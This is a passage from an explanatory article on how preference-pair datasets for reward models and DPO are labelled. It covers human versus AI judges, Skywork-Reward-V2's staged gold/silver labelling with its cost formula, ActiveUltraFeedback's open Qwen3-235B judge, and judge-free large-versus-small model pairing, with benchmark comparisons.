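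Chatbot Arena votes were the best training data for predicting other Chatbot Arena votes but among the worst overall. Reward models evidently learn different things from website voters than from annotators who follow written instructions, so "human-labeled" is about as vague a description of the judge as "AI-labeled".

A large base model can make up for a small dataset. The 70B reward model from the HelpSteer2-Preference project averages 71.6 on the same benchmarks, ahead of ArmoRM and of GPT-4o used as a judge. It is almost nine times the size of ArmoRM, so running it over hundreds of thousands of responses takes a lot of compute.

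### Why teams keep using AI labels

AI labels are cheap and consistent, and in the comparison above, GPT-4's were about as useful as the best human-judged set. AI can also label tasks that ordinary annotators can't judge. Liu and colleagues found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on math and coding questions, because few annotators are experts in every kind of problem.

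They also measured how often different labelers matched their verified human labels. On objective questions, language models alone matched 75% of the labels, and people without help from language models matched 81%. Language models that followed human guidance and saw similar pairs already labeled by people matched 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%, in the same order.

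The comparison is biased toward the combined method, because the verified labels came from annotators who consulted language models and followed guidelines that language models had drafted. Labelers using the same guidelines would naturally agree with those labels more often. The comparison still shows that the human contribution mattered, since language models alone came last on both kinds of question.

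An AI judge's consistency is useful only if its preferences are acceptable. In their early annotations, Liu and colleagues noticed strong biases that differed between language models. These biases were especially a problem for questions with several defensible answers, where the choice of judge has the most influence.

### Many judges in Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Liu and colleagues took the pairs from more than 40 public sources, then checked and corrected the existing labels instead of collecting new responses.

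The first stage, which covered about a million pairs, had eight rounds. In each one:

1. People verified some pairs, which became the "gold" set, with help from search engines and language models.
2. The team trained a reward model on pairs labeled by language models, the "silver" set, and tested it on the gold set.
3. They looked for unverified pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong answer led to a search for eight similar pairs, and a correct answer given with 70% confidence led to a search for three.
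4. Language models labeled the new pairs after seeing similar examples from the gold set. Each model judged a pair several times, and the team then combined the verdicts across models.

The second stage covered the remaining 39 million or so pairs without further human work. The team trained a separate reward model on only the gold set. A pair kept its original label if this model agreed with the label and either the best first-stage reward model or the language models did too. About five million pairs kept their labels this way.

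This procedure doesn't remove GPT-4's influence. The starting data was the first Skywork-Reward dataset, and the first stage also used the 700K mixture, which includes UltraFeedback. The team put all the pairs originally labeled by people into the first stage, so more than 97% of the 40 million began with labels from models or rules. In the second stage, a GPT model's label could remain if it matched the new reward models' predictions.

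The procedure also adds teachers. At first, the labelers included GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, and several Llama and Qwen models. Later the team added GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, and replaced the smaller open models with larger ones, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Combining verdicts reduces the effect of any bias peculiar to one model, but it can't remove biases that most of the models share. Goel and colleagues found that models make increasingly similar mistakes as they become more capable.

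The published list names the labelers but not the share of pairs each one labeled. Since the pairs weren't public as of 2025, outsiders couldn't work out the shares by counting, as they can for ArmoRM. Skywork's second generation is therefore less open about its labels than its first, even though people were more closely involved in producing them.

The 8B Llama model trained on the 26 million pairs averages 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o. The experimental version, which also learned from the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed, averages 88.6, but Zhilin Wang suspected that it had learned something specific to JudgeBench's format. Liu and colleagues had removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, and later also searched the responses for shorter matches. These checks can detect copied text but not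 repeated tuning against the same benchmarks.

Their experience also gives a rough guide to cost. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. The figure is low partly because some of the researchers labeled pairs without pay. For planning, the team splits the budget $B$ into three parts:

$$B \approx c_H\,|D_{\text{gold}}| + c_{L1}\,|D_{\text{silver}}| + c_{L2}\,|D_{\text{stage 2}}|$$

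Here each $|D|$ is a number of pairs and each $c$ is the cost per pair. They suggest $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a language-model label and $0.01 for second-stage filtering. A budget of $50,000 would cover 50,000 human labels, 200,000 language-model labels and 1.5 million filtered pairs. The team's own example splits the money between 50,000 human labels and 500,000 language-model labels, which leaves nothing for the second stage.

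### An open judge in place of GPT-4

*ActiveUltraFeedback* kept UltraFeedback's prompts and rating criteria but replaced GPT-4 with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It also replaced the responses with new ones from 30 open-weight models in 12 families. Anyone can store the judge's weights, so researchers can check, extend or repeat its ratings for as long as a copy exists.

The judge rates each response separately on UltraFeedback's four criteria, but the team doesn't simply take the number from 1 to 5 that it outputs. They read the probability $p_k$ that the judge assigns to each possible score and compute the average:

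$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\, p_k$$

If the judge gives a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.4, the score is the weighted average, 4.4. If it had to output a single whole number, it would give a 4, and the response would tie with many others. In the team's tests, whole-number scores produced ties in 14.7% of pairs, while the averaged scores produced none. Letting the judge reason before answering made the results worse, because the judge then put almost all the probability on one number. Reasoning also cut the labeling speed to about a fifteenth.

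The team then trained DPO policies and separate reward models on several versions of the data. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy column averages four tests, covering math, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The reward model column shows results on RewardBench 2.

| Pairs | Judge | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
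| New responses, best against a random other | Qwen3-235B | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| New responses, large predicted gap (DRTS) | Qwen3-235B | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| New responses, large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | Qwen3-235B | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | None | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The first two rows are the closest comparison to replacing GPT-4 in UltraFeedback. They use the same prompts and a similar pairing rule, and their results differ by less than the team considers meaningful (0.8 points for policies and 2 for reward models). The responses changed along with the judge, so the effects of the two changes could have offset each other. On the individual tests, the new data gave a larger gain in chat and none in instruction following. Still, the result suggests that a project can do without GPT-4's labels and lose little measured performance. It doesn't show whether the two reward models prefer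 the same responses.

Choosing better pairs helped more than changing the judge. DRTS and DeltaUCB use a reward model that estimates both a response's quality and its own uncertainty, then select two responses that probably differ widely in quality, so the judge has to rate only those two. For about 61,000 prompts and four ratings per response, this takes about 490,000 ratings, compared with 7.3 million to rate all 30 responses to each prompt. The team rated every response in advance so that it could compare methods, and its experiments used about 200,000 hours of processor time. An open judge has no per-call fee, but running it still requires paying for hardware.

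Preferences learned from GPT models and others can still affect which responses reach the judge, because the reward model that chooses the pairs is built on a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with its main network frozen. The team also tried using a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as the judge. It scored higher than Qwen3-235B on RewardBench 2, but policies trained on its labels were significantly worse in early experiments, so the team dropped it.

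### Recipes that use no judge

The method in the last row of the table needs no judge. For each prompt, a large model and a small one from the same family each write a response, and the large model's response is automatically the chosen one. Geng and colleagues proposed this in 2025, arguing that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports that the developers of two fully open model families, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, used the approach in 2025. Earlier open models such as Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 relied on AI judges to score responses.

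The method worked well for DPO but poorly for training reward models, where it did worse than labeling random pairs. It also lost much of its advantage when policies were trained with IPO or SimPO instead of DPO. The team attributes both problems to a lack of variety, since the same two models write every pair. Projects that need a reward model, for example to relabel their policy's responses, still need a judge or an existing reward model such as Skywork-Reward.

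Leaving out the judge removes GPT-4's labels from this step, but the policy still learns preferences from the model that wrote the chosen responses. When Qwen3 32B writes all of them, DPO makes the policy more likely to produce text like Qwen3 32B's, including its formatting and phrasing. A record of who labeled the pairs would not show this influence.
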